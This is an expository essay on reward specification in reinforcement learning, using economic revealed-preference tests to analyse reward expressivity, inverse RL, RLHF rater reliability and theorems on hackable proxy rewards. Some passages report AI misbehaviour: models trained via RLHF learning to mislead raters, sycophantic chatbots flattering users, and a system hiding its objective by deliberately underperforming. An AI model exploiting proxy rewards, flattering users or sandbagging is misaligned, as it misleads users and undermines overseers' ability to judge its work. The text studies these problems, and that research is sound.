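The two acceptable policies on the left cannot both be better than the two on the right. The four occupancy measures are the corners of a parallelogram, and a linear function cannot be higher at both ends of one diagonal than at both ends of the other.

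Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of the temporal γ-indifference axiom. In the second state, the designer prefers action 2 if action 1 was taken in the first, and action 1 if action 2 was taken. Changing the first action therefore reverses the preference, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference. Including the first action in the state description solves the problem. The same problem arises in a grid world when the task is to keep moving in any one direction.

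Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of several settings, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting a reward could express only some of the sets. Because returns are linear in d, a linear program can decide whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set. That is too strong, because in the three-action example a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable deterministic policies.

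Some goals concern what a program could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate show that in any one environment some Markov reward ranks policies correctly for such a goal, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the goal does not depend on what is possible. The designer has to know in advance which states the program can return from to write the correct reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including temporal logic and multiple rewards, by what each can express.

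### Objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure

Many goals that no fixed reward expresses are still functions of d. If W(d) is concave, each extra share of time on one state-action pair adds less to W than the one before, as with an extra loaf of bread. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this form, which other researchers call concave-utility reinforcement learning. In these problems, the gradient ∇W(d), the list of rates at which W rises with each entry of d, replaces the reward vector.

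| Aim | W(d) | Reward for a pair (s, a) at d |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | R·d | R(s, a) |
| Imitate an expert with measure e | −Σ (d − e)² | 2(e − d) |
| Explore (entropy) | −Σ d ln d | −ln d − 1 |
| Cover everything evenly | Σ ln d | 1/d |
| Help the worst-off of k users | lowest of R₁·d, …, R_k·d | reward of the worst-off user |

The reward is the same at every d only in the first row. In the exploration row, a pair's reward is higher the less often the policy visits it. In the last row, W has a kink wherever two users tie for the lowest return, and either user's reward can be used there. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of their returns. No single Markov reward can therefore reproduce the worst-off rule's ranking, unless the same user is worst off under every policy.

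Limits on how often a program may enter a dangerous state also fit this form, through a penalty that grows as the share of time spent there rises above the limit. A penalty on variance does not fit, because it makes W convex. For example, a policy that earns 0 for certain and one that earns 2 for certain both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 1. The diversity objective in one well-known method for learning varied skills does not fit either. Zahavy and colleagues show that the method maximises a convex function of the skills' occupancy measures.

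Economists studying risk also replaced a fixed weight with a gradient. Machina's generalised theory allows preferences to be smooth without being linear in the probabilities. Bardsley (1993) explains in *Local utility functions* that a "local utility function" then approximates the value of a small change in risk, but does not stay the same when the change is large.

### The old-weight and new-weight tests for concave objectives

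The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangents. Let R⁰ = ∇W(d⁰) be the weights at the earlier policy and R¹ = ∇W(d¹) the weights at the later one. The tangent at d⁰ gives the first line, and the tangent at d¹ gives the second:

W(d¹) − W(d⁰) ≤ R⁰·(d¹ − d⁰)

W(d¹) − W(d⁰) ≥ R¹·(d¹ − d⁰).

If the total falls at the old weights, the right side of the first line is negative, so W has fallen. If the total rises at the new weights, the right side of the second line is positive, so W has risen. These are the same results as for goods, but the proof does not assume that any household or program picked the best available option. It does require knowing the trade-offs in W at the point in question, as Sen's supporting weights do. The two lines also bound the size of the change, which purchases cannot do.

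For example, suppose there are one state and two actions, so d is again the list of action probabilities, and let W = ln d₁ + ln d₂. The weights at d are (1/d₁, 1/d₂). *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes this W, apart from a factor of −2, as one of its objectives for programs that have no reward to pursue. It notes that this objective may push a program more strongly than entropy does towards even coverage. Suppose the program starts at (0.2, 0.8), where the weights are (5, 1.25), the total is 2 and W is −1.83.

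| New d | Total at old weights | Total at new weights | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2 → 1.63 | 2.89 → 2 | −1.83 → −2.41 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 2 → 2.75 | 1.83 → 2 | −1.83 → −1.43 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2 → 3.88 | 2.95 → 2 | −1.83 → −1.56 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2 → 4.63 | 8.22 → 2 | −1.83 → −2.41 |

The move to (0.9, 0.1) more than doubles the total at the old weights, but W falls. The weight of 5 was right when the program took the first action a fifth of the time, but it is far too high once the program takes it nine times in ten. The move to (0.4, 0.6) passes the new-weight test, and W rises by 0.41, which is between the limits of 0.17 and 0.75 set by the two lines. At (0.7, 0.3) W also rises, but the tests are inconclusive. In this example the new-weight test confirms an improvement for any d₁ between 0.2 and 0.5, although W stays above its starting value until d₁ reaches 0.8. This is because W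 peaks at 0.5, and beyond the peak, moving back towards the start raises the total at the new weights.

At the peak, (0.5, 0.5), the weights are (2, 2) and every policy has the same total. The totals need not be equal at the best point in general, but d is best exactly when no feasible policy has a higher total at d's own weights. If no policy has a higher total, the first line shows that none has a higher W. If some policy does, a small enough step from d towards it raises W, so d is not best. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) builds on the equivalence between these problems and mean-field games, in which each of very many players faces a reward that depends on what all of them do.

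The best policy's own weights may therefore be useless as a fixed reward. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward has the same best policies as the objective. Every fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its best ones, but covering two actions evenly requires a policy that randomises.

A training method can avoid this by updating the weights during training. Hazan and colleagues' procedure estimates the current d, uses ∇W(d) as a reward, finds the best policy for that reward and mixes a little of it into the current policy. From (0.2, 0.8), the best policy for the weights (5, 1.25) always takes the first action. Switching to it completely would send W to minus infinity, but giving it a weight of 0.375 in the mixture produces (0.5, 0.5). Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function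 Approximation*, extend gradient rewards to environments with too many states to list. Apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, their best method comes within ε of the highest W after a number of runs that grows roughly as 1/ε², as it does for ordinary rewards.

The tests have to compare policies by d, because W may be concave in d without being concave in the policy's action probabilities, as Hazan and colleagues show for entropy. Also, d is an average over many runs, so it may not describe any single run. Suppose a program tosses a coin once to choose between two actions, then repeats the chosen action forever. The average d is (0.5, 0.5), which covers both actions equally, but each run covers only one. With an ordinary reward this doesn't matter, because the return calculated from the average d equals the average return over the runs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in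 Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives examples in which a policy chosen for the average over infinitely many runs does markedly worse when there are only a few.

### A fixed total and no dominance

If a household gets more of every good, and more of each is better, we can tell without any prices that it is better off. Economists say that the new bundle dominates the old one. No policy can dominate another in this way, because the entries of every occupancy measure sum to 1. Policies differ only in how they divide their time, and we need weights to judge whether one division is better than another.

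Because the total share of time is fixed, adding a constant c to every reward changes nothing that matters:

(R + c)·d = R·d + c.

When adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same, but adding a constant to every price can change the ranking of bundles of goods. At prices of 1 for a loaf and 8 for a metre of cloth, the first year's 10 loaves and 4 metres were worth 42, and the second year's 16 loaves and 3 metres were worth 40. If both prices rise by 1, the first bundle is worth 56 and the second 59, so the second now ranks higher.

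A ratio of two returns therefore has no meaning by itself. In the three-action example, switching from the uniform policy to always taking *b* raises the true return from 5/3 to 3, an increase of 80 per cent. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, the same switch raises the return by 11 per cent. The quantity index is a ratio, so it has no direct counterpart for policies, and the tests have to use differences, as the two lines above do. The sign of a reward is also arbitrary. The weights (5, 1.25), (3.75, 0) and (0, −3.75) all give the same ranking of policies.

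The constant does matter if runs can end early and the designer adds up rewards only until the end. The visits then no longer sum to a fixed number, and subtracting 1 from the reward for every step favours policies that finish sooner. The effect disappears if the model treats the end as a state that lasts for ever and receives the same constant.

One policy can still beat another on several rewards at once. In the three-action example, moving probability from *a* to *b* raises both the true return and the proxy return, even though it lowers the probability of *a*. This dominance is between returns, so it exists only after someone has chosen the weights.

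## What a trained policy reveals about its objective

A household's purchases are evidence about its welfare because the household itself compared the bundles, at prices it had to pay. Training also compares policies, but it ranks them by the proxy reward, so the policy it selects can be worse under the true reward than another available policy. In the three-action example, suppose the proxy reward is (0, 2, 3) and the true reward is (0, 3, 2). Maximising the proxy produces a policy that always takes *c* and earns a true reward of 2, although always taking *b* was possible and would have earned 3. We would therefore be wrong to infer from the policy's choice, as we would from a household's, that *c* is at least as good as *b*.

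### The missing link between reward and welfare

The premises of the test for goods are not what goes wrong here:

| Premise | Policy trained on a fixed proxy |
|---|---|
| One chooser with one ranking | Holds: training ranks policies by R̃·d |
| The same ranking throughout | Holds as long as the proxy stays fixed |
| The chooser picks the best option available | Holds roughly, if training works well |
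| Something better is always close by | Has no role, since there is no budget to leave unspent |

Without the last premise, the choice of *c* shows only that *c* is at least as good as the alternatives according to the proxy.

W was the household's own ranking of bundles, so the household case had a fifth premise, that the chooser ranks options by W. Training doesn't guarantee this, and using the proxy return as evidence for it would be circular. If training starts from the uniform policy, the proxy return rises from 5/3 to 3 and the true return rises from 5/3 to 2. If it starts from the policy that always takes *b*, the proxy return rises from 2 to 3 and the true return falls from 3 to 2. In both cases, the rise in the proxy return shows that training worked, but not whether the true return rose.

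Prices and rewards also play different roles. A household maximises W by adjusting its purchases to prices, which limit what it can buy. Training maximises the reward itself, within limits set by the environment, and no one who cares about W has adjusted anything in response to the reward.

To restore the link, someone who ranks options by W has to do the choosing. That person might perform the task or judge the program's output.

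### Inverse reinforcement learning as a list of inequalities

Suppose an expert performs the task, and the expert's policy is optimal for the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such behaviour to the reward. If dᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure, the reward has to satisfy

R·dᴱ ≥ R·d for every feasible d.

This is revealed preference again, because the expert could have produced d but produced dᴱ instead. Every feasible d is an average of corners, so checking the corners is enough, and this gives a finite list of inequalities that are linear in R. The list can be very long, since ten states with four actions each allow about a million deterministic policies.

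Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a version that needs only one inequality per state and action. Let the reward depend only on the state, and let P_π and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and under action a. The value V of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The expert's action is best in every state if no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

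(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the delivery robot example, let γ = 0.9, and let the reward be r for each step in the depot and q for each step on the road. An expert leaves the depot at once. Under this policy, the road is worth 10q and the depot is worth r + 9q, so the inequality is 10q ≥ r + 9q, or q ≥ r. The demonstration shows only that the reward for a step on the road is at least as large as the reward for a step in the depot.

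Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies these inequalities whatever the expert did, because it makes both sides equal. Similarly, a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases. Excluding the zero reward hardly helps, because a reward of 0.001 for whatever the expert did, and 0 for everything else, also fits.

Even among sensible rewards, many fit the same behaviour. If the expert in the three-action example always takes *b*, the inequalities require only that *b* earn at least as much as *a* and *c*. This rules out the proxy (0, 2, 3), but (0, 3, 2), (2, 3, 0) and (0, 3, −50) all satisfy the inequalities, and by symmetry so does a third of all possible rewards. A household that buys both goods reveals more, because prices show its exact trade-off between them if W is smooth. If it spends everything on bread, we learn only that cloth was not worth its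 price. Optimal policies usually resemble this second case, because they lie at a corner of the polytope, which is optimal for a whole range of rewards.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the others, which a linear program can find. If rewards must lie between 0 and 3, this gives (0, 3, 0) in the example. This reward has the right best policy, but it can rank other policies incorrectly. Moving from the uniform policy to (0, 0.3, 0.7) lowers the return under this reward from 1 to 0.9, while the true return rises from 1.67 to 2.3.

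A designer who only wants to match the expert doesn't need to know the reward. If d is close to dᴱ, then R·d is close to R·dᴱ for every reward of limited size. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This doesn't help the designer judge a policy that is meant to differ from the expert's.

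### Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

More demonstrations of the same task do not remove the ambiguity about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains unknown even with unlimited data. Observing an optimal policy cannot rule out any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal.

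One such change is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ(s₀) at the start:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount. Suppose the robot's true rewards for (wait, leave, drive) are (0, 0, 1). With Φ = 0 for the depot and Φ = −10 for the road, they become (0, −9, 2). The new rewards seem to penalize leaving, but a robot that leaves at once still has a return of 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, and one that waits forever still has a return of 0.

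The two reward vectors are interchangeable only in this environment. Suppose ice blocks the exit and each attempt to leave succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A robot that keeps trying has a return of 0.78 under (0, 0, 1) and −0.39 under (0, −9, 2). Waiting still gives 0, so trying to leave is better under the first reward and waiting is better under the second. The problem is worse when rewards can also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fitted perfectly in the old environment can then imply any expected reward in the new one.

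An expert who keeps trying to leave the icy depot rules out (0, −9, 2). Observing someone act in several environments helps identify their reward, just as observing a household at several price vectors helps identify its preferences. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier research found two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their own method checks every available environment and requests the next demonstration in the one that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The choice of environment matters even when the rewards are built from the same features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026)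 describes two grid worlds that differ only in layout. A reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the expert takes an action less often the more reward it would lose. In the three-action example, suppose the probabilities are proportional to e⁰, e³ and e², or about 3.5, 70.5 and 26 per cent. The logarithm of 70.5/26 is 1, which is the difference in reward between *b* and *c*, and the other differences can be found the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that in general such an expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave the average reward over next states the same. But the observer has to know how the expert errs. Someone who takes *c* out of habit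 will make *c* look better than it is, and Skalse and colleagues warn that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

### Afriat's test applied to machines

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Afriat's theorem can be used to test this assumption. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) applies it to an enemy radar that adapts to whatever it is tracking. A drone's manoeuvres serve as the price vectors, and the radar's responses serve as the bundles. If Afriat's inequalities have a solution, that solution gives a utility function the radar could be maximising.

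Krishnamurthy points out that the drone's operators can choose their manoeuvres to make the test as informative as possible, whereas in classical inverse reinforcement learning the observer only watches. The monograph also covers noisy measurements, which could make an optimal radar fail the test. The noisy version adds just enough slack to the inequalities to make them solvable, then calculates how often noise alone would require that much. The observer can cap the chance of wrongly rejecting an optimal radar at, say, 5 per cent. Another version covers choosers who see the situation imperfectly and give up some utility to get better information. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) uses it to estimate the utilities of agents built on language models.

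These tests recover the chooser's utility. An enemy radar's utility doesn't measure how well the drone is doing, and the utility recovered from a policy trained on a proxy need not match the true reward. In the three-action example, such a policy takes *b* when offered *a* and *b*, and *c* when offered *a* and *c* or all three. These choices are consistent and reveal the order *a*, *b*, *c*, from worst to best, but the true reward ranks *b* above *c*. The tests can fail to recover even the chooser's own objective if the chooser anticipates them. Krishnamurthy discusses, for example, how a radar can hide its utility by deliberately responding less well.

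### A person choosing between two outputs

Human judgments of outputs give more direct evidence about W. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to maximise the predicted reward. Because the rater sees both answers, we don't need prices to show that the rejected one was available. If the rater ranks answers by W, can see everything that affects W and makes no mistakes, then picking *b* over *c* shows that *b* is at least as high as *c* on W.

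Raters' ranking of outputs doesn't show how much better one output is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. If raters always prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the rewards (0, 3, 2) and (0, 3, 1) for (*a*, *b*, *c*) both fit. A policy that tosses a fair coin between *a* and *b* has an expected return of 1.5 under either reward. A policy that always takes *c* earns 2 under the first and 1 under the second, so the ranking of outputs doesn't determine which policy is better.

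Reward models usually estimate the sizes of reward differences from the raters' disagreements and mistakes, using the same assumption as for the imperfect expert. If *b* is worth 1 more than *c*, the model predicts that raters will pick it 73 per cent of the time; if it is worth 3 more, 95 per cent. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if raters make errors of exactly this kind, unlimited comparisons of complete runs are enough to determine how the reward ranks policies in that environment. Other kinds of error can bias the estimate. Suppose *c* is worse than *b* because of a flaw that is hard to spot, and raters pick *c* 60 per cent of the time. The model will value *c* at 0.41 more than *b*, and further comparisons will make that figure more precise without correcting it.

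It is also hard to infer people's reasons from their choices. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a study in which readers compared passages by human writers and by AI. The researchers required written reasons because a bare choice can reflect the reader's values, an unclear task or a near tie. Raters also see only some pairs of outputs. If they prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, we can reasonably infer that they prefer *b* to *a*, but the reward model has to extrapolate to score an output unlike any of the three. Training can produce many such outputs unless someone keeps collecting new comparisons.

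Judging whole policies in this way is harder still, because people see only a sample of what a policy does. If a policy fails badly once in a thousand answers, a rater who reads a hundred of them has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If each failure does as much harm as 5,000 good answers do good, the rater will probably prefer a policy that does far more harm than good.

### How far raters' choices can be trusted

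Some ratings don't seem to express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. Those are extreme cases, but 17 per cent of 281 pairs of ratings for requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. This violates the first premise, that there is a single ranking. Random errors would mostly make the data less informative, but these are not entirely random, since in one of the two datasets the less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful.

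Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem, because training can exploit them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), raters took 1.47 points off comments with faulty reasoning when they didn't know who had written them, but only 0.42 when a label said the author was human. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references and overlooked factual errors. A policy trained on ratings like these can improve its score by adding references.

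*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on a reward meant to capture human approval won more approval without becoming more reliably correct. The raters' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people much less, which suggests that the reward was more to blame than RLHF itself. Having people check an AI judge does not fully solve the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers planted in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos.

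People may also choose correctly by their own standards, but those standards may not be the designer's. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, gives the clearest examples. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. This is close to an ideal revealed-preference test, since everyone had tried every option, and 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. For most of these people, the choice is good evidence about W if W is the pleasure of the conversation, but hardly any evidence if W is the quality of the advice.

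Ratings show the same pattern, though less consistently. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model different instructions and tested how often it stayed correct when a user pushed back. It was right 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent when told to be strongly sycophantic. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and each person saw only one version, so the ratings are not choices between versions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. Talking to a measurably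 sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average, and there was little sign that users' choices would push developers towards more harmful sycophancy.

One developer went wrong by relying on such choices. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT after training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update. Three days later it began to withdraw the new version, which had been flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

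## When two linear rewards rank all policies alike

A proxy reward, whether it came from raters' choices or a designer's guess, would be safe to maximise if no change of policy could raise the proxy return and lower the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues asked which pairs of rewards have this property. If the program can adopt any policy, almost no pairs do except those that rank every policy in the same order.

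### Hackable, equivalent and trivial pairs

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, with occupancy measures d and d′, such that

R₁·d′ > R₁·d and R₂·d′ < R₂·d.

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, including ties. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return.

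In the three-action example, the true reward (0, 3, 2) and the proxy (0, 2, 3) are hackable, because switching from always taking *b* to always taking *c* adds 1 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return. The reward (10, 16, 14) is equivalent to the true reward, because it is twice the true reward plus 10. A constant reward is trivial and is unhackable with any other reward because its return never rises, which also makes it useless as a proxy.

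The pairs that would help a designer are unhackable but neither equivalent nor trivial. In such a pair, one reward has ties where the other has a strict preference. For example, (0, 1, 1) is such a proxy for (0, 3, 2) if we consider only the three deterministic policies. The proxy gives *b* and *c* the same reward, but it never ranks a worse action above a better one. If proxies like this were safe in general, designers could ignore fine distinctions.

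### A direction in which two rewards disagree

A move from d to d′ changes the return by R·(d′ − d). Any part of R that is perpendicular to all such differences therefore has no effect on the ranking. Remove that part from both rewards, and call the remainders f for the proxy and g for the true reward. In the three-action example, the entries of every difference sum to zero, so this means subtracting the average, 5/3, from each entry:

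f = (−5/3, 1/3, 4/3), g = (−5/3, 4/3, 1/3).

With more states, the removed part also includes potential shaping. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. S′-redistribution, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines, raises the reward for reaching one possible next state and lowers it for another so that the average stays the same. It doesn't change R(s, a), which is that average. Adding a constant is potential shaping with the same Φ in every state.

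Two non-trivial rewards are therefore equivalent on the set of all policies exactly when f is a positive multiple of g. The angle θ between f and g, the projected angle, is then zero. If it isn't, let

v = f/|f| − g/|g|.

Since f·g = |f||g| cos θ, and cos θ is below 1,

f·v = |f|(1 − cos θ) > 0

g·v = −|g|(1 − cos θ) < 0.

A step along v raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the example, the projected angle is about 38 degrees and v is about (0, −0.46, 0.46), so the step moves probability from *b* to *c*. A step along v is possible from any policy that gives every action some probability, because f and g, and so v, are directions in which d can change. The two rewards are therefore hackable.

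### Sets of policies that contain an open set

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues extends this to much smaller sets of policies. If a set contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on the larger set are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, all policies with slightly different action probabilities are in it too. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable, but it doesn't otherwise restrict the transition probabilities.

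The proof has to relate an open set of policies, which is a region of action probabilities, to v, which is a direction in the space of occupancy measures. As in the delivery robot example, d is not linear in the action probabilities, so a small region of policies could conceivably produce a set of occupancy measures too flat to allow a step along v.

This cannot happen. Policies in an open set take every action with positive probability, so they visit every state. Their action probabilities can then be recovered from d in every state, so no two of them have the same d. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state, and d has |S||A| entries that must satisfy |S| flow equations, so both spaces have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. By invariance of domain, a theorem in topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to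 open sets. Within a small open region of policies, d can therefore move a short distance in every direction, including v. Since the weights are the same everywhere, two rewards that rank the policies in this region the same way also rank all other policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds for two natural sets of policies that training is likely to produce, because both contain open sets. One set consists of all policies whose return is within some ε of the best. The other consists of all nearly deterministic policies, which in each state give some action a probability of at least δ, for a δ below 1.

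The proxy (0, 1, 1) ties *b* and *c*, which is harmless only as long as the policy cannot mix in a little of *a*. A policy that takes *a* 1 per cent of the time and *b* otherwise has a proxy return of 0.99 and a true return of 2.97. Always taking *c* has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Switching to *c* therefore gains 0.01 on the proxy and loses 0.97 on the true reward, although both policies are nearly deterministic and within 1 per cent of the best possible proxy return. If the first policy took *a* only 0.1 per cent of the time, the gain would be even smaller and the loss no smaller.

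### Finite sets of policies

Unhackable proxies exist when the program has a finite number of policies. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms it might clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | no |
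| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | no |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |

In the second row, cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 2). In the fourth row, cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3). The proxy in the last two rows is safe as long as the kitchen is worth no more than the other two rooms together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for what a designer can leave out, other than checking every pair of sets of rooms.

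Even the safe proxies in the table become hackable if the robot can randomise. In the first row, suppose the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to tossing a coin, then cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true return falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues generalise the finite case in their second theorem. They state that, for any reward and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same d, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the original reward but not equivalent to it. The proof idea is to change the original gradually into its opposite, which reverses every strict preference. Each preference must become a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie has not reversed any preference, so it is unhackable with the original. For example, on the way from (0, 3, 2) to its opposite,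 the reward can pass through (0, 2.5, 2.5), which ties *b* and *c*.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem also requires the occupancy measures not to all lie on one straight line. If they do, every difference in return is a multiple of a single number, so the first tie makes all the returns equal and the reward becomes trivial. The delivery robot's policies fail this condition because the occupancy measure for tossing a coin lies on the straight line between those for waiting and leaving at once. Every reward therefore either ranks tossing a coin between the other two or ties all three. Any set of two policies also fails the condition. Larger sets usually satisfy it, so the correction is small.

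Linearity restricts the possible rankings of a finite set too. Skalse and colleagues consider two states, 0 and 1, in which the action chosen, also 0 or 1, is the next state. The program starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. Let V₀₁ be the return of the policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and so on. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies, only 12 can come from a reward. The reason is that, for every reward,

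V₀₀ + V₁₁ = 1.5 V₀₁ + 0.5 V₁₀.

The two returns on the left cannot both be higher than the two on the right, nor can they both be lower, which excludes eight orderings. The unequal weights exclude four more, such as V₀₀ < V₁₀ < V₁₁ < V₀₁.

The same equation limits which ties a proxy can have. Suppose the true order is V₀₀ < V₀₁ < V₁₁ < V₁₀. Rewards of 0 and 3 for the two actions in state 0, and 2 and 1 in state 1, give returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, which tie V₀₀ with V₀₁ and keep the rest in order. But no reward can tie V₀₁ with V₁₁ and keep the rest in order, because V₀₀ would then equal the average of V₁₁ and V₁₀, which must both be higher than V₀₀.

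### Wrong models of the environment

A planner with the right reward can still rank policies incorrectly if its model of the environment is wrong. Programs that plan ahead often use a world model, a learned estimate of the transition probabilities. For example, a planner using the delivery robot's shaped rewards (0, −9, 2) would rank leaving and waiting in the wrong order if its world model left out the ice at the depot.

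*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if, with the same reward, some pair of policies has opposite rankings under the two models. As with rewards, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial.

The proof has to be different because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. It uses the gradient of each return with respect to the action probabilities. If the two gradients at some policy point in different directions, some small change in the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout an open set, the two models rank all policies alike, because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere.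 The theorem on rewards follows as a special case.

A finite set of policies guarantees less for transition models than it does for rewards. The paper gives an example with two states and three policies, where the first policy earns 1 at every step, the second earns less, and the third earns nothing. Every transition model ranks them in this order, so no coarser model can safely replace the true one.

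The paper also gives a guarantee for policies whose returns differ by more than a small margin. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns are scaled to the same range, and the world model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.001. When γ is 0.9, a policy that beats another by more than about 0.009 in the model cannot lose to it by more than about 0.009 in the real environment. When γ is 0.99, the limit is about 0.09 because errors build up over a longer future.

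### Two price vectors

The argument with v also applies to prices. A household can change the quantity of each good separately, so nothing has to be removed first, and two price vectors rank all bundles alike only if one is a multiple of the other. In the bread and cloth example, the old prices were (1, 5) and the new ones (1, 8). The direction v = p⁰/|p⁰| − p¹/|p¹| is about (0.072, −0.012), or 6.2 loaves gained for each metre of cloth given up. The household gained 6 loaves and gave up 1 metre, which raised the total at the old prices and lowered it at the new ones. Any exchange at a rate between 5 and 8 loaves per metre would have done the same.

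If relative prices change at all, some changes in consumption count as growth at one year's prices and as decline at the other's. The revealed-preference test still works, because it uses a year's prices only to compare the bundle the household chose at those prices with other bundles.

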